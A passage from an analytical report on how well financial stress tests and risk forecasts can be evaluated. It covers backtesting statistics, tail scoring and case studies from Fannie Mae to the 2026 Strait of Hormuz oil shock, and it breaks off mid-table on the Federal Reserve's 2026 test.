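The test is good at catching very bad models, but a model with twice the stated miss rate still stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and a correct model has an 11% chance of leaving it. Suppose 90 of 100 banks have correct models and the other ten have models with twice the stated miss rate. About 15 banks would leave the green zone, and around ten of those would have correct models.

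A supervisor needs about 1,700 trading days, or almost seven years, to tell whether bad days occur 1% or 2% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 17,000 days, or nearly 70 years. These figures are too low because bad days tend to cluster.

A scenario forecast has the same problem when the bank tests it only on extreme days. If one day in 100 counts as extreme, ten years provide 25 of them. Suppose the bank rejects a 90% interval when five or more of the 25 outcomes fall outside it. The bank then has a 10% chance of rejecting a correct interval and a 42% chance of accepting one that covers only 80% of outcomes. Ten years of extreme days therefore provide about as much evidence on a 90% interval as one year of ordinary trading does on a 99% limit.

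### The forecaster's dilemma

Counting misses also ignores their size, so a loss just over the limit counts the same as one five times as large. A score can take size into account. In the usual score for a 99% value-at-risk, the penalty is 99% of the amount by which a loss exceeds the limit, or 1% of the distance to the limit on other days. With a limit of £100 million, the penalty is £198 million for a £300 million loss and £1 million for a day with no gain or loss. Setting the limit very high avoids the first kind of penalty but increases the second every day. Expected shortfall has no such score of its own, but Cai and colleagues cite work showing that it can be scored together with value-at-risk.

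After a crash, it is tempting to score only the crash and ask who saw it coming. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show why this picks the wrong people. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, of which a third of the variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" one always forecasts 0. The "extremist" takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5. If we treat the outcomes as losses, these are the average squared errors:

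| Forecaster | All outcomes | Worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best in a disaster. The worst 5% of losses average about 2.1. Only a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecast averages 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.2, which is 1.1 too high. The extremist loses this advantage when most of the variation is predictable, which is not the case in financial crises.

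The problem remains when forecasters give a whole probability distribution. A common score for distributions is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which calculates the Brier penalty for the forecast probability of falling below each possible threshold and adds up the penalties over all thresholds. When only the worst 5% of outcomes are scored, the extremist still does better than the perfect forecaster, with a CRPS of 0.79 against 0.96 (lower is better).

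The solution is to score every day but add up the penalties only for thresholds in the tail. This penalizes the extremist for forecasting a likely disaster on days that turn out quiet. With this score, the perfect forecaster gets 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The order is right again, although the gap between the first two is so small that detecting it would take a lot of data. For single-number forecasts, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides one that also gives extra weight to a chosen range of values without discarding the other cases.

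A supervisor can also safely choose days by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, the supervisor could take all the days on which a bank put the chance of a large loss above 5% and count how many large losses followed.

In the daily replay test, a reviewer can also limit the evaluation to days with large moves in the stressed factors, because the forecaster was told those moves and gains nothing by exaggerating them. Picking the days with the largest portfolio losses would bring the dilemma back.

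Tail scores don't make up for a lack of tail data, though. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could tell a normal distribution from a fatter-tailed one, with about five observations expected in the tail. The ordinary log score, which uses all the data, did much better than the tail scores when the tail was far out. This is mostly because of a mathematical result that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the best possible test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data. But real market models aren't exactly right, and one can get the better log score by describing ordinary days well. It therefore makes sense to report both scores, and to be suspicious if they disagree.

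### Where more evidence can come from

Pooling data from several countries adds crises to the record, but it assumes that the countries' markets respond in the same way. An oil shock may raise share prices in an oil-exporting country and lower them in an oil-importing one. Forecast errors in different countries also tend to go the same way during a global crisis. If the errors for 20 countries have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average carries as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about two, independent countries. The same problem arises when counting banking crises that arrive in waves.

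Milder events are much more common, but testing forecasts on them assumes that large shocks work like small ones. A bank can partly check this assumption by sorting its results by the size of the market move. Suppose its 90% intervals cover 91% of days with small moves, 87% with medium moves and 78% with large ones. It should expect even lower coverage in a crash. Steady coverage would tell the bank less about a crash than a decline does, because some mechanisms, such as the forced gilt sales of 2022, only start once a move is large enough.

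In a simulated market, an analyst can generate as many crashes as needed and knows the right answers, so can test whether a method recovers the truth when the world works as the simulation does. In the S&P 500 experiments, the shocks follow a normal distribution and the index has a constant daily volatility of about 1.2%. A 9% fall in one day would be more than seven standard deviations and practically never occur, even though the data used to fit the model include 2008. The good coverage in those experiments is therefore evidence only about ordinary days.

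A simulation is more useful when it breaks the method's assumptions, as when Cai and colleagues gave ACSA the wrong noise level. A bank could go further by simulating forced sales that its forecasting model doesn't account for and measuring how far coverage drops.

### A test over several months

Capital scenarios cover quarters or years, so a good record at forecasting one day ahead isn't enough, and longer forecasts can be tested far less often. *A Three-Factor Hull–White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (Qadi, Schröder and Medda, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test of a system that turns a path for US interest rates into a range of outcomes for markets and the economy.

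The system uses a Hull-White model, a standard tool for pricing interest-rate products, to simulate paths for the yield curve, which is the set of interest rates on loans of different lengths. A vector autoregression then converts each path into weekly changes in five variables: US shares, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, an index of economic activity, inflation, and a measure of how much bank shares lose on the market's worst days.

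Every 13 weeks from January 2017 to June 2024, the researchers re-estimated the whole system using only earlier data and forecast 4, 12 and 26 weeks ahead. That gave 31 forecasts at each horizon. Here is how often the 80% intervals contained the outcome, for the three variables that change every week:

| Variable | 4 weeks ahead | 12 weeks ahead | 26 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 74% | 81% | 90% |
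| Economic activity | 94% | 74% | 84% |
| Bank tail risk | 90% | 84% | 97% |

Qadi and colleagues used the Kupiec test, which checks whether the number of misses is consistent with the stated rate. The test rejected two of the nine results, activity at 4 weeks and bank risk at 26 weeks, both because the intervals were too wide. The researchers conclude that the forecasts are well calibrated in the other seven.

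That is probably too generous, because 31 forecasts are too few for a powerful test. The test would reject an 80% interval as too narrow only if it contained 20 or fewer of the 31 outcomes. An interval that really covers 70% of outcomes would pass about 69% of the time.

The timing of a test can make a pass meaningless, as happened with the policy rate and inflation. The intervals for the policy rate at 26 weeks and for inflation at 12 weeks both had 100% coverage. But the forecasts were 13 weeks apart, so the target weeks always fell at the same point in the quarter. The Federal Reserve never changed its rate in those weeks, and no inflation figures came out, so the correct forecast was always zero. The researchers therefore excluded both results from their accuracy comparisons.

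Because of the same spacing, each horizon was tested in only 31 of about 390 weeks, so a crash lasting a few weeks could fall largely between tests. The 26-week share forecasts are for the return in a single week half a year away, not the total return over the half-year. A bank's capital depends on losses that build up over the whole period, so correct coverage for one distant week is limited evidence about a capital scenario.

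The researchers also compared the system with simpler ones. The system had the best CRPS in two of the nine cases, the same vector autoregression without any interest-rate input was best in six, and a model that used only each variable's own past was best in one. The largest gap between any two scores was 4.4%, too small to mean much with 31 forecasts. The yield-curve forecasts did slightly better against the alternatives, with the lowest error in 13 of 20 comparisons, but none of the differences from a forecast of no change was statistically significant.

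Qadi and colleagues tested whether supplying the scenario in advance improved the vector autoregression's forecasts. As in the daily replay test, they gave it the path that interest rates actually took. The forecasts improved in only 5 of 15 cases, and the typical error for shares 26 weeks ahead rose from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points.

Qadi and colleagues conclude that the system is valuable because, unlike the simpler models, it can produce a distribution for any interest-rate path a supervisor specifies. But if knowing the true path rarely improved its forecasts between 2017 and 2024, there is little reason to trust the distribution it produces for a hypothetical one.

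For example, when interest rates of all lengths rise by two percentage points over 26 weeks, the system's median forecast is that US shares gain about 9.7 percentage points more than they would without the rise. Qadi and colleagues explain that such rises usually came with economic growth in their data, which start in 2010, and they warn against reading the result as the effect of tighter monetary policy. In 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation, US shares fell.

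## How past scenarios compared with the crises that followed

One crisis provides a single outcome, which is too little for a statistical test of coverage. But it can show which part of a scenario was wrong if a reviewer asks the same questions of every case. The first three are whether the scenarios included the trigger or an event that works in the same way, whether markets and the economy responded as the scenario specified, and whether the losses were about right. The fourth is whether governments or central banks changed the outcome, because if a rescue prevented losses, their absence is not evidence that the forecast was too pessimistic.

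Here are brief answers for five cases:

| Case | Trigger covered? | Response compared with the scenario | Losses | Effect of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Yes | Worse | Far higher | Rescue after the failure |
| Irish banks, 2010 | Partly | Worse | Far higher | A guarantee passed the banks' losses to the state |
| US banks in the pandemic, 2020 | Only as a recession | Mixed | Far lower | Very large |
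| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | No | Opposite direction | Not tested | Guarantee of deposits after the failure |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Yes, but too short | Milder for growth and shares | Too early to tell | Helped and hurt |

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from US lenders and guarantee the payments to investors. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. From 2002 their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test. Both companies reported more capital than the rule required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the US Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

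In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. The scenario included a fall in house prices, which triggered the real crisis. OFHEO had found that the worst mortgage losses in any group of neighbouring states were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, so its scenario used the path of house prices in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. Prices rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default, and then fell to 11% below their peak. In the real crisis, US house prices fell 18%.

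The milder house prices explain only part of the failure. Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's model the true path of house prices and interest rates, and it still predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Since the market moves were correct, the remaining error has to come from the last step, which translates market moves into losses.

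OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut its errors during the housing bust by about half. Adding borrowers' credit scores, local unemployment and whether the lender had checked the borrower's documents would have cut them further.

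How much warning a better test would have given depends on what the supervisor could have known:

| Version of the test | When capital would have looked too low |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and house prices | Not before the companies failed |
| Updated model with the extra variables, OFHEO's house prices | About a year before |
| Updated model with the extra variables, actual house prices after 2006 | At the end of 2006 |

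Nobody could have run the last version in 2006, because it uses house prices from later years. The second version is a fairer standard. It would have given a warning in mid-2007, when house prices were already falling, so even a well-maintained test would not have given one very early.

Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for choosing a scenario milder than the crisis, because a test harsh enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it saves. Neglecting the model is harder to defend, but they suggest one reason was that the law required OFHEO to publish the whole model, down to the individual coefficients. Any important change therefore meant a cumbersome revision of the rules. The test also left out new business, and the loans that contributed most to the companies' failure were made in 2007 and 2008.

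### The Irish banks that passed in 2010

In July 2010, European supervisors published stress tests of 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The pass mark was a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6% (Tier 1 is a broader measure of capital than CET1). Both Irish banks in the exercise passed, with Allied Irish Banks at 6.5% and Bank of Ireland at 7.1% in the worst scenario. Four months later Ireland asked for a rescue, which came to €85 billion.

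The scenario included a recession and a fall in the price of government bonds. But it applied the losses only to bonds that banks held for trading, which were a minority of their government bonds. The test also did not examine what would happen if depositors and other lenders withdrew their money, as they did from the Irish banks that autumn.

The exercise also left out the bank with the largest losses, Anglo Irish Bank, which the state already owned. Ireland had guaranteed most of its banks' debts in 2008. When the estimated cost of rescuing Anglo rose again in September 2010, the government's deficit for the year reached about 32% of GDP. Investors stopped trusting the guarantee, and the banks that had passed the test lost their funding too. Testing only those two banks' own loans could not have revealed this risk, because it came from Anglo and the state's finances.

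In March 2011 Ireland's central bank published a new stress test, for which outside consultants had examined the banks' loans. The central bank told Allied Irish Banks to raise €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland to raise €5.2 billion, although the earlier European test had found no shortfall at either. The Irish test also set a higher standard, so not all of the difference is forecast error.

### The pandemic

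The Federal Reserve published its 2020 scenario on 6 February, a few weeks before the pandemic shut much of the US economy. It described a severe recession without mentioning a disease:

| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10%, in the third quarter of 2021 | Almost 15%, in April 2020 |
| Fall in GDP | 8.5% | About 9% |
| Fall in US shares | 50% | 34%, regained by August |
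| House prices | Down 28% | Up about 10% in 2020 |

In the scenario, the Federal Reserve's models projected that banks would lose over 6% of their loans in nine quarters. US banks wrote off less than 1% in 2020 and 2021 together. A reviewer who had seen only the first two rows would naturally have forecast losses larger than the scenario's.

One reason is that unemployment was above 10% for only four months, while in the scenario it rose for a year and a half. The larger reason is probably policy. Congress sent money to households and businesses and raised unemployment benefits, lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to near zero and promised to buy company bonds. Household income rose in the spring of 2020 even as millions of people lost their jobs. The loss models were estimated from data on recessions in which people who lost their jobs also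 lost their income.

By June the Federal Reserve knew about the pandemic and ran three new scenarios, with a fast recovery, a slow recovery and a second dip. Projected loan losses ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion, higher than in the February scenario and even further above actual losses. Knowing about the pandemic therefore did not improve the loss forecast. But we can't tell whether $560 billion was a wrong estimate of losses without government support, because the government did provide support. For the same reason, the case is poor evidence that US banks could have survived 15% unemployment on their own.

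### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, much of it in long-dated bonds bought when interest rates were very low. Bond prices fall when rates rise, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% by February 2023. The bonds that the bank planned to hold until they matured were then worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' capital. After the bank sold other bonds at a loss and announced that it needed new capital, depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

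The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero or fell back to it. Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have held their value or gained in such a scenario. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve added an experimental shock with rising rates, but only for the trading books of the eight largest banks. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that the rules did not yet require it to be tested.

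A scenario with rising rates alone would not have been enough either. Accounting rules let the bank record those bonds at cost, so its reported capital would hardly have changed unless depositors left and forced it to sell. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. A useful scenario would have combined higher rates with a run, because higher rates lowered bond prices, which frightened the depositors.

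The bank's own liquidity tests came closer, showing shortfalls from mid-2022, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. When the bank's model showed that it was taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, managers changed the model's assumptions. On 12 March the authorities guaranteed all the bank's deposits and offered other banks loans against bonds at face value, so no one knows how far the run would have spread without this help.

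### The oil price after the Strait of Hormuz closed

The 2026 closure is the best-documented case, because several forecasters published numbers just before or during it. To judge those numbers, a reviewer needs to know how the oil price moved, but the published accounts conflict. Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026) puts the wartime peak for crude at $115 a barrel, which is below the official monthly averages for April and October.

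One source of confusion is that Brent has two prices. The spot price is for a cargo about to load, and the futures price is for delivery a month or two later. They are normally close, but EIA's *Brent crude oil spot prices surge past futures price in April* (2026) reports that the spot price was more than $25 higher early that month, as buyers scrambled to replace missing cargoes. Here is the spot price, from EIA's *Crude Oil Prices* (2026) and the agency's monthly outlooks:

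| 2026 | Brent spot price | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| February | $71 on average | War begins on the 28th |
| March | $103 on average | The strait closes |
| April | $117 on average | Spot price far above futures |
| May | $118 on the 1st, $93 on the 29th | Lost oil output peaks |
| June | $98 on the 1st, $84 on the 15th | Prices fall |
| July | $84 on average | Shipping recovers, then attacks resume |
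| August | $91 on average | New US blockade of Iran's exports; attacks in the Red Sea |
| September | $114 on average | Attacks on Saudi Arabia's bypass pipeline |
| October | $124 on average | Tanker attacks continue; oil stocks keep falling |

Prices then fell, and Brent futures were at $93 by 4 December (AsiaOne, *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop*, 2026). According to tanker-tracking data in Pan's *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (2026), Gulf oil exports in November were more than 80% of their pre-war level, even though ships were still hitting mines in the strait.

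### Forecasts from before the war

Oxford Economics' *Iran and the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) came out on 27 February, the day before the war, and gives each scenario a probability:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| The strait stays open and energy flows normally | 45% |
| Low-level disruption: ship traffic halves for two months, and oil supply falls by 4 million barrels a day | 30% |
| Tensions ease and the oil price drops | 20% |
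| Iran halts traffic for up to a week, and oil reaches $140 | 5% |

The seven-day limit was a clearer mistake than the 5% probability, since one closure doesn't show that 5% was too low. Oxford Economics ended its worst scenario after a week because it reasoned that Iran would struggle to keep the strait shut against a rapid international response. The four probabilities added up to 100%, which left nothing for a longer closure. Giving even 2% to an "anything else" branch would have alerted readers that the list might be incomplete.

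In that scenario, Oxford Economics assumed too short a closure and too strong a price reaction. It expected a week-long halt to take oil to $140, but spot Brent was $90 on 10 March, ten days into the war, and averaged $103 over the month. The two errors partly cancelled, so the $140 was fairly close to the $131 that Brent reached on 15 September. A reviewer who compared only the peaks would overrate the scenario.

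The EIA's forecasts can mislead in the same way. These are its successive estimates of the average Brent price for 2026, as reported in Commersant's *brent spot prices dropped to 69 per barrel in 2025* (2026), Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* (2026), the EIA's own autumn outlooks and Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*:

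| Forecast published in | Average for 2026 |
|---|---|
| February | $58 |
| March | $79 |
| April | $96 |
| September | $91 |
| October | $96 |
| November | $97 |

The February figure was a central forecast that didn't include a war, so it isn't evidence of how well the agency understood the effects of one. The April figure nearly matched the actual annual average but got the path of prices wrong. It included an average of $115 for the second quarter, and since the first quarter had averaged $80, that leaves about $95 for the second half of the year. The forecast therefore had a single peak followed by a decline, while the real price had a second and higher peak in the autumn. An airline that planned its fuel purchases around the April forecast would have been wrong for most of the year.

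### Forecasts made during the closure

Once the strait had closed, forecasters knew the trigger but still had to guess how much oil would be lost and for how long. The ECB's two scenarios from March put Brent at $119 with 40% of the flows disrupted and at $145 with 60%.

Whether those prices were right depends on how the disruption is measured. About 20 million barrels of oil a day normally went through the strait. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Oil disruptions from Iran war to continue through next year, US says*, gives an average of 4.9 million for the second quarter, about 75% less than normal. On that measure the disruption was worse than in the ECB's harsher scenario, and the scenario's price of $145 was much too high. But Gulf producers rerouted part of this oil, and Saudi Arabia was sending more than 5 million barrels a day through its pipeline to the Red Sea. The EIA estimates that producers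 had to shut down an average of 8.5 million barrels a day of crude output from March to July, about 40% of the normal flow through the strait. That matches the milder scenario, and April's average price of $117 is very close to the $119 in that scenario. The ECB could easily have avoided the ambiguity by saying whether "disrupted" referred to ships, exports or output.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie published three scenarios at a time when, according to JPT's *Prolonged Strait of Hormuz Crisis May Send Oil Near $200/bbl by Year-End*, Brent was above $105. Wood Mackenzie's *Strait of Hormuz closure risks greatest global energy supply shock in decades* describes them:

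| Scenario | The strait | Oil at the end of 2026 | World economy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Peace | Reopens by June | About $80 | Growth slows from 3% to 2.3% |
| Summer Settlement | Largely closed until September | Not stated | Growth below 2%, with a shallow recession in the second half |
| Extended Disruption | Largely closed all year, with renewed fighting | Close to $200 | Shrinks by up to 0.4% |

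The US and Iran reached an understanding in early summer, as in Quick Peace, and then the fighting resumed, as in Extended Disruption. But Extended Disruption assumed that more than 11 million barrels a day of output would stay shut down, and by September the figure was 4.8 million. According to the Ship & Bunker report, which draws on the Associated Press, tankers kept oil moving by crossing the strait at night with their location signals off and passing their cargo to other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman.

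All three scenarios treated the strait as closed until some date and open afterwards. None had it partly open for months, with more oil getting through as shippers adapted. At $93 in early December, the price was much closer to the peace scenario than to the war scenario, although there was no peace. This doesn't refute the $200 forecast, which assumed a loss of 11 million barrels a day until the end of the year. That didn't happen, so the forecast was never tested.

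### Errors in duration and errors in response

A forecast can go wrong because the disruption lasts longer or shorter than assumed, or because prices react differently to a disruption of the assumed size. To separate the two, a reviewer can look for revisions in which the forecaster changed only one of these assumptions. The EIA's monthly outlooks contain a good example of each.

In early July, as ships returned to the strait, the agency lowered its price forecast, according to World Oil's *EIA boosts oil production forecast after Strait of Hormuz reopening* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Global oil output to return to pre-Iran war level by year's end* (2026) reports that the agency expected oil output and trade to recover fully by the end of the year. A month later, after new attacks on tankers, it expected disruption to last through 2027. The agency had misjudged how long the disruption would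 last because it guessed wrong about the war, and a better model of the oil market would not have prevented the error.

In the revision between September and October, by contrast, the error was in how the EIA expected the price to respond to lost output. In September it assumed that the Gulf would lose 5.7 million barrels a day of output in the fourth quarter. In October it cut that to 4.5 million, which should have lowered its price forecast for the quarter, but it raised the forecast by $14, to $105.

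The same thing shows up in the outcomes:

| 2026 | Gulf output lost (million barrels a day) | Brent spot price |
|---|---|---|
| May | 10.9 | Fell from $118 to $93 |
| July | 5.0 | $84 on average |
| August | 5.8 | $91 on average |
| September | 4.8 | $114 on average |

The output figures are estimates. The agency first put the August figure at 6.7 million and revised it to 5.8 million a month later. But no plausible revision would remove the contrast between May and September. Oil cost about as much in September as in May, although less than half as much output was missing.

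Two things had changed. In September, attackers hit the Saudi pipeline and temporarily stopped its flow, closing the main route around the strait. Oil stocks had also been shrinking. The EIA estimated that they fell by 3.9 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.0 million in the third, or about 630 million barrels in six months. With less oil in storage, each new interruption has a larger effect on the price.

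The price response depends partly on how long the closure lasts. A scenario that assumes a short closure also assumes, perhaps without its author noticing, that storage tanks are still full. An analyst who wants to lengthen the closure from two months to eight needs to keep a running total of the oil taken from storage and make the price more sensitive as that total grows, rather than just hold the price at its two-month level for longer.

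Stocks also help explain why the price didn't go higher in the spring. The September outlook had world production of oil and similar fuels falling by 5.6 million barrels a day in 2026, from 106.2 million to 100.6 million, and consumption falling by 1.7 million, to 102.6 million. The world had produced 1.9 million barrels a day more than it used in 2025, and it could lose that surplus without using less oil. The remaining 2.0 million came out of storage. So consumption had to fall by less than a third as much as production. *EIA Sees Weak Global Oil Demand Limiting Price Spike from Hormuz Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the agency had already said in June that weak demand could limit the rise in prices. A scenario with the same closure but no surplus at the start would have needed a much higher price.

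### Shares, growth and loans

The forecasts were further off for the economy than for oil. The EIA's October outlook has the US economy growing by 2.1% in 2026, the same as in 2025. Its September outlook has world growth slowing from 3.4% to 3.0%. Wood Mackenzie measures world growth differently, so the slowdowns are easier to compare than the levels. Even its most optimistic scenario, in which the strait was open again by June, had growth slowing by 0.7 percentage points, nearly twice the EIA's 0.4.

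Share prices were furthest from what most people would have put in a scenario. In the Bank of England's 2025 stress test, oil more than doubles and US shares fall 57%. Brent almost doubled, from $63 in December 2025 to $124 in October 2026, but US shares had set a record in April, when oil was nearly as expensive. The Bank's scenario also includes a collapse in world trade and a much higher UK interest rate, so this comparison doesn't test that scenario. But it shows the risk of copying the fall in shares from one scenario into another with a similar oil price.

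It is too early to judge the credit losses. Companies can usually pay higher fuel bills for a while out of savings or new loans, so defaults tend to come well after the price rise. A lender estimating these losses should also consider the prices of refined fuels as well as crude oil. US diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon in September, when petrol cost $4.35, because refineries could not make enough diesel. A scenario that specified only the price of Brent would have understated the damage to road hauliers.

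Government policy both eased the shock and added to it. Naval convoys helped tankers through the strait, and on 29 September the US announced that it would release 40 million barrels from its emergency reserve, equal to about 13 days of the fall in world stocks at the third-quarter rate. But the US blockade and new sanctions reduced Iran's exports. Iran's lost output rose from about 0.4 million barrels a day between March and July to 1.2 million in September, while Iraq's lost output fell from 2.6 million to 0.8 million. In a war, one government's policy may add to a shock, though scenario writers often think of policy as softening it.

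### Are stress tests better in a crisis than before one?

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, argue that stress tests of whole banking systems are poor at warning of a crisis but can be quite effective for managing one. As far as they know, no such test before 2008 identified the dangers that were building up. On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three big banks collapsed within two months.

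One of their two reasons why early warnings fail is that the models are close to linear and mostly leave out spirals such as forced sales, so only an enormous shock produces any damage. But real crises rarely begin with an enormous shock. Across 43 banking crises in 30 countries, output typically shrank after the crisis had started, so a scenario that begins with a deep recession has the order of events backwards.

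The other reason is timing. Before a crisis, borrowers are paying on time, profits are high and property is rising in value, so banks start the test looking unusually strong. People are also least willing to take a severe scenario seriously then. Before 2007, the gap between the rate at which banks lent to each other and the expected central bank rate was usually 10 to 15 basis points. It later passed 300 basis points, a figure that would have been ridiculed in a scenario before the crisis.

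Borio and colleagues work through a test that a cautious bank might have run in February 2007 on bonds backed by mortgages and other loans. These bonds had little history, so Borio and colleagues follow the common practice of treating them like company bonds with the same credit rating. They then apply the highest default rates ever recorded for each rating, mostly from the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as the one in the worst year since 1990. The actual losses were still larger for every rating except AAA, the highest.

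In a crisis these obstacles are smaller, because the weak spots are visible, banks already look fragile, and managers are frightened enough to listen. The main success is the US stress test of 2009. But Frame and colleagues point out that the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, and they consider this promise critical to the test's credibility. The test's success is therefore only partly evidence for stress testing.

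The European test of 2010 is a counterexample, since supervisors ran it during a crisis and the Irish banks still passed. Borio and colleagues could answer that they recommend only tough, properly designed tests, and this one was neither. That is a fair reply, but if every failed test counts as badly designed, no evidence could contradict their claim. It would be easier to check the narrower claim that a crisis test helps when it covers the institutions with the largest losses, includes their funding, and has money behind it. The 2009 test met at least the first and last conditions, and the 2010 test met none of them for Ireland.

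The cases give more support to the claim about early warnings, though they suggest that the models were not always the main obstacle. Silicon Valley Bank's own liquidity tests revealed a problem months before it failed, and its managers didn't fix it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's supervisor could have had about a year's warning from data it was able to collect. Both warnings would have come after interest rates or house prices had started to turn, so Borio and colleagues seem right that a test in calm times is unlikely to find much. Repeating a test often with fresh data gives a better chance of detecting when the calm ends.

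### The danger of picking cases with hindsight

All five cases are famous because something dramatic happened. A stress test that led a bank to raise capital in time, or that gave a false alarm, would leave no crisis to write about, so looking only at crises is the same mistake as scoring forecasters only on disasters.

In *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), Alfaro and Drehmann ran simple stress tests for a large set of past banking crises instead of a few chosen ones. Unless the economy was already weak, the great majority of scenarios based on a country's history were milder than what followed. This is much better evidence than five stories for the claim that scenarios drawn from past data tend to be too mild. It provides no evidence about false alarms, because every case in the sample is a crisis.

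Suppose supervisors in 20 countries each run one test a year for 25 years, for a total of 500 tests. At the rate of 1.8% a year found earlier for rich countries, about nine of those tests would cover a year with a banking crisis. If the tests raised 100 alarms and caught six of the nine crises, someone who studied only the crises would find a success rate of two in three, but would miss the 94 alarms that were not followed by a crisis. Some of those 94 warnings might have helped prevent one, but there is usually no way to tell.

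Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. If ten forecasters each publish four scenarios, and the 40 oil prices are spread evenly between $50 and $200, one of them will be within $2 of any price in that range. The forecaster who published it will look like an expert on the Gulf, even if the match was luck. Institutions can also judge themselves too kindly. *Crisis?* reports that ECB officials felt vindicated by their reverse stress test when the strait closed, even though some banks had focused on tariffs.

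A reviewer can guard against this by choosing the forecasters before looking at the outcome and scoring every scenario they published by a fixed date. Under that rule, the reviewer can't judge Oxford Economics only on the scenario in which Iran stopped the tankers. The reviewer must also score the other three, in which the strait stayed open and which had a combined probability of 95%.

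## How supervisors set capital requirements with scenarios

The Federal Reserve uses a single hypothetical recession scenario to help decide how much capital each large US bank must hold, even though past scenarios have often missed the crisis that followed. A scenario or loss model that is too harsh makes banks hold capital they don't need and may reduce lending, while one that is too mild leaves them with too little capital when the next crisis begins.

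### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, and a severe global recession follows. Here are the main moves in that scenario and the previous year's:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| GDP | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
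| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Three-month interest rate | Falls to 0.1% | Falls to 0.1% |
| Ten-year interest rate | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |
| Spread on BBB-rated company bonds | Widens to 5.0 points | Widens to 5.7 points |

When it designs a scenario, the Federal Reserve starts from published guides that limit the values it can choose for variables such as unemployment and house prices. It then uses a small model of the US economy to calculate GDP, household income, inflation and parts of the interest-rate path so that they are consistent with the rise in unemployment. In earlier years, staff used judgement to adjust the output of a similar model.

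GDP falls much less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, although unemployment reaches the same peak. That doesn't necessarily make the test too easy. In the 2007–09 recession, GDP fell about 0.8% for each percentage point that unemployment rose. The ratio is also about 0.8 in the 2026 scenario, but it was 1.3 in the 2025 one, so the new paths for GDP and unemployment are more consistent with that recession.

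Eight banks with large trading businesses also face a global market shock, a set of sudden price moves that the Federal Reserve applies to their trading positions. Those eight, along with Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, must absorb the default of their largest trading counterparty.

The Federal Reserve then feeds the scenario and each bank's data into its own models, which project losses, income and capital over nine quarters. In results published in June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recover to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank would stay above the legal minimum of 4.5%. The combined ratio falls by only 1.6 points because the banks keep earning interest and fees, which absorb much of the loss.

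This was the smallest fall in any test since at least 2020. The fall in 2025 was 1.8 points, and the Federal Reserve breaks down the change:

| Reason for the change | Effect on the CET1 ratio (points) |
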